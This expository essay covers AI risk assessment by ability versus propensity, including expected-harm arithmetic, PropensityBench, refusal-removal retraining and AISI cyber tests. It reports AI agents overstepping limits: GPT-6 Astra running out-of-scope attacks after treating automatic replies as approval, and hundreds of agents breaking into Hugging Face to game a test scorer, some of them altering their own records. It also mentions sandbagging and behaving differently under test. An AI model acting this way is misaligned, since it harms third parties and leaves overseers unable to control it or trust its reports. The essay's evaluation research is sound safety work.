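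A system can also arrive at a harmful goal through its own reasoning about means. An agent that cares only about finishing a report by Friday may work out that the figures it needs are on the hospital's server and that breaking in would help. In this case, the agent's specific ability matters, meaning whether it could break in with the tools, access and time it has on this job, and so does its willingness to do it.

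Mistakes and side effects don't require a harmful goal. An agent told to free some disk space may delete patient records because it mistakes them for duplicates. It needs access to the files, but it doesn't need to be able to produce that outcome reliably. A less skilful agent may be more likely to make this mistake, so a test of a model's maximum capability is a poor guide to the risk.

| Source of the harm | Ability that matters | Protection from the model's present inclinations |
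|---|---|---|
| A user's request | Success if the model tried, under any prompt a user might find | Good, as long as refusals hold |
| Retraining or theft | Success after the retraining an attacker could afford | Very little |
| The system's own reasoning about means | Success with the tools and access it has on the job | Good, if it rejects harmful means |
| A mistake or side effect | Causing the harm at all, with or without control | Depends on how careful it is |

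OpenAI makes a similar division for GPT-6 Astra, which followed GPT-5.6 Sol. *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes that the model meets OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and lists two routes to severe harm that safeguards must cover: malicious people using the model, and the model itself taking unauthorised action.

### Opportunities, attempts and successes

Ability and inclination both affect how much harm to expect. Let $N$ be the number of opportunities to cause some harm, $T$ the event that the system attempts it, and $A$ the event that the harm occurs. If the system never causes the harm without trying, the expected number of harms is

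$$H = N \times P(T) \times P(A \mid T)$$

Suppose two systems each have a million opportunities to cause a harm. The first attempts it once in a million opportunities and would succeed half the time, so $H = 1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.000001 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. The second attempts it once in a hundred opportunities but succeeds only 0.1 per cent of the time, so $H = 1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.001 = 10$. If we tested only ability, we would rate the first system 500 times as dangerous, although we should expect the second to cause 20 times as many harms.

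The order reverses if a thief steals both systems and retrains them to attempt the harm every time. In a million attempts, the first would succeed 500,000 times and the second 1,000 times. So a developer who wants to know which system is more dangerous must first decide whose goals to worry about.

The formula can also give the wrong answer when testers measure its two rates separately. Suppose a system could succeed at a harm in 1% of situations and attempts it in 1% of situations. If its attempts are unrelated to its chances of success, we should expect 100 harms in a million opportunities. But an agent that treats the harm as a means to something else has a reason to attempt it only where it expects to succeed. If it judges its chances perfectly, all 10,000 of its attempts succeed. $P(A \mid T)$ is the success rate in the situations where the agent would choose to try, which may be much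 higher than its success rate in a test that makes it try everywhere.

The expected number of harms also does not reflect how they are distributed. The first system's expected half a harm could come from rare, unrelated attempts, or from a one-in-a-million chance that some event prompts every copy of the system to make an attempt at once, which would cause about 500,000 harms. Copies of a model have the same parameters, so it would be rash to assume that they decide independently.

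### What a clean record rules out

The first system is safe mainly because it hardly ever tries, and it is difficult to establish this by testing. Suppose testers run 10,000 independent trials and see no attempts. The highest attempt rate $p$ that is still compatible with this result, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, satisfies

$$(1-p)^{10{,}000} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{10{,}000}$$

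A system that attempts harm in an average of 3 out of every 10,000 opportunities would have about a 5 per cent chance of making no attempts in 10,000 trials. Over a million opportunities, it would make about 300 attempts and, if half succeeded, cause about 150 harms. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without an attempt.

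Even these figures apply to real use only if the trials resemble the situations the system will meet there. Testers who write ten scenarios and run each a thousand times learn a lot about those ten situations but little about any others.

Testers can get a tighter bound by testing in situations where an attempt is more likely. Suppose they know that a system would attempt the harm only in a certain kind of situation, which makes up one in a thousand of the situations it encounters. If they run all 10,000 trials in situations of that kind and see no attempts, the rate there is at most about 3 in 10,000, and the overall rate is at most about 3 in 10 million. This only works if the testers are right about which situations are dangerous.

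### Success, failure and refusal

A test of ability can give a useful positive result after only a few trials. If a model breaks into a well-defended network several times in a row, it is able to do so under those conditions. If it fails, it may lack the skill, but the cause could also be a badly worded prompt, a missing tool or too little time. If it refuses, the testers learn nothing about its ability, since a developer can train a model to refuse requests it couldn't have carried out.

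Successful test runs can put a lower bound on how often a system succeeds, as tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) show. The institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with no planted route into it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 that were not cut short, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. If runs are independent, 12 successes out of 12 imply a success rate of at least 78 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

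That figure applies only to the conditions of the test. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models ran without their safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and an error in the set-up gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended. The National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on security, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. GPT-6.2 Astra has the general ability to attack hardened systems, but whether it has the specific ability to break into a particular company depends on that company's defences and on how the attacker gets access to the model.

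The result is also a lower limit on the models' capabilities, because better tools, a bigger budget or human help might let them do more. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* quotes AISI as saying that the models' capabilities probably exceed what AISI has reported. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret. It didn't succeed with the tools and budget it had, but AISI has found in other work that raising the limit on computing power changes how capable a model appears. Failure is stronger evidence of inability when testers have tried many methods and given the model generous resources, and stronger still if they can explain what the model lacks.

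Successes need checking too, since AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities.

### Versions trained without refusals

A developer can get around refusals by making and testing a second version of a model that doesn't refuse. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate what a skilled attacker could do with gpt-oss-120b. They assumed that the attacker could not build such a model from scratch, but had good training software, could collect specialised data, and could spend millions of dollars on computing.

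The researchers first trained the model further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it maintained its performance on a general science test. They then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity, with practice problems and access to the web.

One biology test asked for long written answers about dangerous subjects. The released model scored 0.0 because it refused to answer, while the researchers put human experts' score at roughly 20 per cent. After the additional training, the model did better than the experts. Its original score was therefore a very poor measure of its ability. Wallace and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to the end of refusals and partly to new skill, so the final score overstates what the released model could do without retraining. The final score is still useful to someone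 worried about attackers who retrain models, because such attackers would add skill as well.

The results in cybersecurity look more like an absent ability than a suppressed one. The original model never refused these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Training on 264 practice challenges improved results on professional-level challenges only slightly, and the gain was within the margin of error. Other methods, such as letting the model choose the best of several next steps, added at most four percentage points. In the simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints.

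Wallace and colleagues also found that most of the causes of the model's failure were general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too soon on promising approaches. This makes the negative result more convincing, since it explains why training in cybersecurity didn't help. But it also suggests that the inability might not last, because a later model that was better at long tasks could overcome these weaknesses without special training in attacks.

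The same success rate can also amount to a usable ability in one setting and not in another, depending on how many attempts are practical. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional-level challenge to solve 75 per cent of them. An attacker searching for flaws in a private copy of some software might be able to make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures on a live system would probably attract attention.

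The retrained versions scored below o3, another OpenAI model, on most of the company's own tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the "High" capability level in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to assess severe risks. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss-120b was also below that level, even when retrained with OpenAI's own methods.

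This is good evidence about attackers who are no better at retraining than OpenAI was in 2025, but others may find better methods. Wallace and colleagues say they may have underestimated what retraining can achieve, because their training data were limited, their tools were simple, and an attacker might restore some of the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

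They also compared gpt-oss-120b with open-weight models that were already available, and concluded that releasing it would add little to the risk. They point out that a series of such releases could still add up to a large increase. If each new model were 5 per cent more capable than the best one before it, no single release would seem important, but fifteen would double what an attacker could do.

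### Thresholds for ability

OpenAI's definition of "High" is about ability. A model reaches this level if its capabilities significantly increase the risk from existing routes to severe harm. In biology, for example, it would have to be able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get without it. A model that always refused to give this help could still reach this level.

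This makes sense as a precaution against retraining and theft, because an attacker can often remove a refusal with less effort than it takes to add a missing skill. It also means that crossing a threshold doesn't show whether a model is likely to cause harm. OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra had reached the critical level in cybersecurity and released it with safeguards, so the case for the release depended on those safeguards and the model's conduct, and no longer on a lack of capability.

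The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in 2025, lists dangerous capabilities and dangerous propensities separately as sources of risk. A developer that follows this division can't use a good result on one to rule out risk from the other. Thresholds are harder to define for propensities, because rewording the instructions may remove a model's willingness to break a rule but usually doesn't remove its ability to solve a problem.

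### PropensityBench

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) measures models' willingness to do something dangerous by giving them simulated tools, so that they need no special skill to do it. Its 979 scenarios cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation, which includes a model copying itself or acquiring resources without permission. In each scenario, a model has a task and can complete it with either a safe tool or a harmful one. The instructions explicitly forbid the harmful tool and describe the damage it would do.

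Every correct call to the safe tool returns an error and a statement that the system, not the call, is at fault. If the model still doesn't use the harmful tool, it receives up to twelve messages that put it under increasing pressure, for example by bringing a deadline closer or threatening to replace the model. With six kinds of pressure, there are 5,874 tasks in all. A model's score is the percentage of tasks in which it uses the harmful tool at any point.

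Across twelve models from 2024 and 2025, the average score was 18.6 per cent before any pressure and 46.9 per cent by the end. A few of the results show how much the models differed:

| Model | Before pressure | Under pressure | Under pressure, harmful tool given a harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
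| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash looked about equally safe before the pressure began but very different afterwards, which tests without pressure would have missed. The last column shows that tool names also mattered. o4-mini used the renamed tools almost four times as often, even though they did the same thing and the instructions still warned against using them. Part of its caution seems to have depended on alarming words in the tool's name.

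The rise under pressure may partly reflect the number of rounds, since the first score covers a single round of up to twelve turns and the second covers up to thirteen rounds. A model with a constant 5 per cent chance of using the harmful tool in each round would reach 49 per cent after thirteen rounds, even if pressure had no effect. The pressure messages probably did matter, because Sehwag and colleagues found that some models made more than 90 per cent of their harmful calls immediately after one. Comparing these messages with the same number of neutral ones would give a better estimate of their effect.

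Sehwag and colleagues also conclude that general capability and propensity are largely unrelated, because the correlation between their propensity scores and a popular ranking of language models was only about 0.10. This is weak evidence, because a correlation of 0.10 across twelve models is compatible with a true value anywhere from about $-0.5$ to $0.64$. Capable models could therefore be considerably safer or considerably more dangerous than weak ones.

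The task can only be completed by breaking the rules, but this doesn't make the set-up unfair, because a model can always give up, as GPT-4o did in about half of the rounds. Real tasks are sometimes impossible too. The scores don't measure how often a model would meet such a situation in ordinary use, which is needed to estimate the expected number of harms. They also don't show whether a model could carry out these actions without a tool that did the work for it.

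### Attacks that nobody requested

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes a test that AISI reported in September 2026. Models did a security exercise in a simulation, and AISI recorded whether they attacked software that was not part of it. To complete such an attack, a model needed both the inclination to attack and the skill to carry it out. GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. AISI had turned off the filters that normally block such activity.

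These percentages count completed attacks, so skill may explain part of the difference between the models. It probably does not explain all of it, because AISI also found that GPT-6 Astra engaged in various unsanctioned attack activities more often than the other two.

GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Some of its attacks may reflect poor judgement about what counts as permission rather than indifference to it. When AISI rewrote the instructions to specify exactly what was in scope, the model still occasionally completed an out-of-scope attack.

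A model may underperform on purpose in a test. It may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested, which AISI considers the main limitation of these results.

By contrast, OpenAI's own tests suggest that GPT-6 Astra misbehaves less than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which describes the model's abilities and risks, reports a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate safety overview, OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall.

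Both sets of results could be right, because they cover different situations. AISI used information from earlier incidents to assess the models, whereas most of a company's programming tasks probably offer little reason to attack anything. Suppose, with invented rates for ordinary tasks, that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaves seriously in 2 of every 10,000 and GPT-6 Astra in 1, while in tempting situations their rates are the ones AISI found. GPT-6 Astra would then misbehave less often overall if fewer than about one task in 2,300 were tempting, and more often if the proportion were higher. When one model does better in ordinary tasks and the other in tempting ones, we can't say which is safer without knowing where people will use them.

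Tests of ability can also reveal inclination by accident. In 2026, AISI was comparing two simulated networks by testing what seven models could do on them. During these tests, which AISI says involved 122 runs, it found that some agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

### The motive behind the Hugging Face intrusion

The clearest example of a harmful goal arising from means-end reasoning is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing agents on security problems when many of them contacted one another and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents communicated and about 700 of them joined the attack.

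METR concludes that the agents' main motive for breaking into Hugging Face seemed to be to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Faults in the test had given some of the agents impossible tasks. They still wanted a passing score, and believed the scorer would check whether they had obtained their answers in the intended way.

The agents were also mistaken about the check they were trying to get round. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without trying to evade it. The paperclip machine made the same kind of error when it produced staples for a forged order.

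A test for hostility towards Hugging Face might well have found none in these agents, and it would not have predicted the attack. A test of their skills could have shown that they were able to break into networks, but not why they would. It might have been more useful to give them an impossible task and see how far they would go to get a good score. Persistence is also an inclination, and too much of it is easiest to see when honest effort can't succeed. PropensityBench runs a similar test with its broken safe tool, and that design now looks less artificial than it did in 2025.

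METR's account of the motive is also less certain than its count of the messages. The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse them. Some of the agents under investigation had altered parts of their own records, though only on a small scale. The investigators inferred the motive largely from the agents' written reasoning, which may not include everything that influenced them.

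The attack is strong evidence that agents' decisions can be linked. If 1,200 agents had decided independently whether to attack Hugging Face, it would have been very surprising for hundreds to do so within a few days of one another. They joined because they could read each other's messages and share the work. A tester who had studied each agent alone would have misjudged both its chance of attempting an attack and its chance of succeeding.

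### Relying on inability and relying on motivation

If a model couldn't break into the hospital's network even after an attacker retrained it, nobody would need to know what it was inclined to do. In the formula for expected harm, $P(A \mid T)$ would be zero, so the result would be zero however often the model tried. In 2024, AISI published a template for making this kind of argument about cyber attacks as part of a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting.

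An attempt rate of zero would have the same effect in the formula as inability, but inability is a more secure basis for safety while it lasts. Testers would have to rule out extremely rare attempts to show that the rate is zero, and one person with a copy of the model could raise it to nearly 100 per cent, as OpenAI did when it trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing. Teaching a model a skill it lacks usually takes more work.

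This argument stops working as models improve. In the 2025 study of gpt-oss-120b, none of the models could complete a simulated network attack without hints. By the end of 2026, two models had done so repeatedly on a network AISI had designed to be much harder. The tests are not directly comparable, but a developer could now hardly claim that its best model cannot attack a network. Keeping the best models private does not preserve the argument for long either. AISI found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as private models released four to seven months earlier.

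Developers also have reasons to let models have some dangerous capabilities. The skills that let a model break into a network are also useful for defending it. A company could remove some specialised knowledge about biological weapons without making its model much worse at anything else, but it probably couldn't remove the ability to find flaws in software and keep the model good at programming.

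Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) that as AI systems become capable of more kinds of dangerous action, what they tend to do will matter more. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between controlling a system's motivations and controlling its options, and argues for work on motivations. Restricting a system's options is useful but becomes harder as it grows more capable, so at some point safety has to depend on the system not choosing the harmful options it has.

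I think this is right about harm that starts with the system's own reasoning. Nobody had to retrain the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and agents that rejected the attack as a means would not have joined it. Good motives also help when users ask for harmful things, since the model can decline. But they offer little protection against someone who steals the model's parameters and can train those motives away. The developer of a model with dangerous abilities therefore needs both to give it good motives and to keep its parameters secure.

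Carlsmith also argues that motivation is hard to test because developers can safely observe a system only where its failure would do little damage, but they need to know how it will behave where failure would be disastrous. If a system has never had a real opportunity to do something catastrophic, its good conduct is evidence about how it treats smaller opportunities. Whether it would behave as well with a catastrophic one depends on how its training generalises, and more tests in safe conditions may not settle that.

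Some tests describe a situation to a language model and ask what it would do, rather than observing what it does. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young criticise these questionnaires because an agent built on the same model receives far more information, much of it irrelevant, and often has to work out for itself that a decision has moral importance. The agent also has tools, can choose from many more actions, and sees the effects of each action before taking the next. They accept that whether questionnaire answers carry over to agents is still an open empirical question, but think there are good reasons to doubt it.

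PropensityBench provides some support for this doubt. When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the harmful tools, they answered "no" more than 99 per cent of the time, but under pressure they used them in nearly half of the tasks. The models evidently knew the rule, so they would have scored almost perfectly on a questionnaire about the rules.

Observing agents in realistic situations is better, but testers still have to think of the situations. AISI found earlier incidents helpful for assessing GPT-6 Astra, but says that a full assessment would also require finding kinds of failure that no previous model has shown. It calls this an open technical problem. Evidence from inside a model might eventually help, because a tester who could read a system's motives wouldn't have to wait for a situation that brought them out. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young judge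 that researchers don't yet understand models' internal workings well enough to evaluate safety rigorously this way, so for now nearly all useful assessments rely on behaviour.
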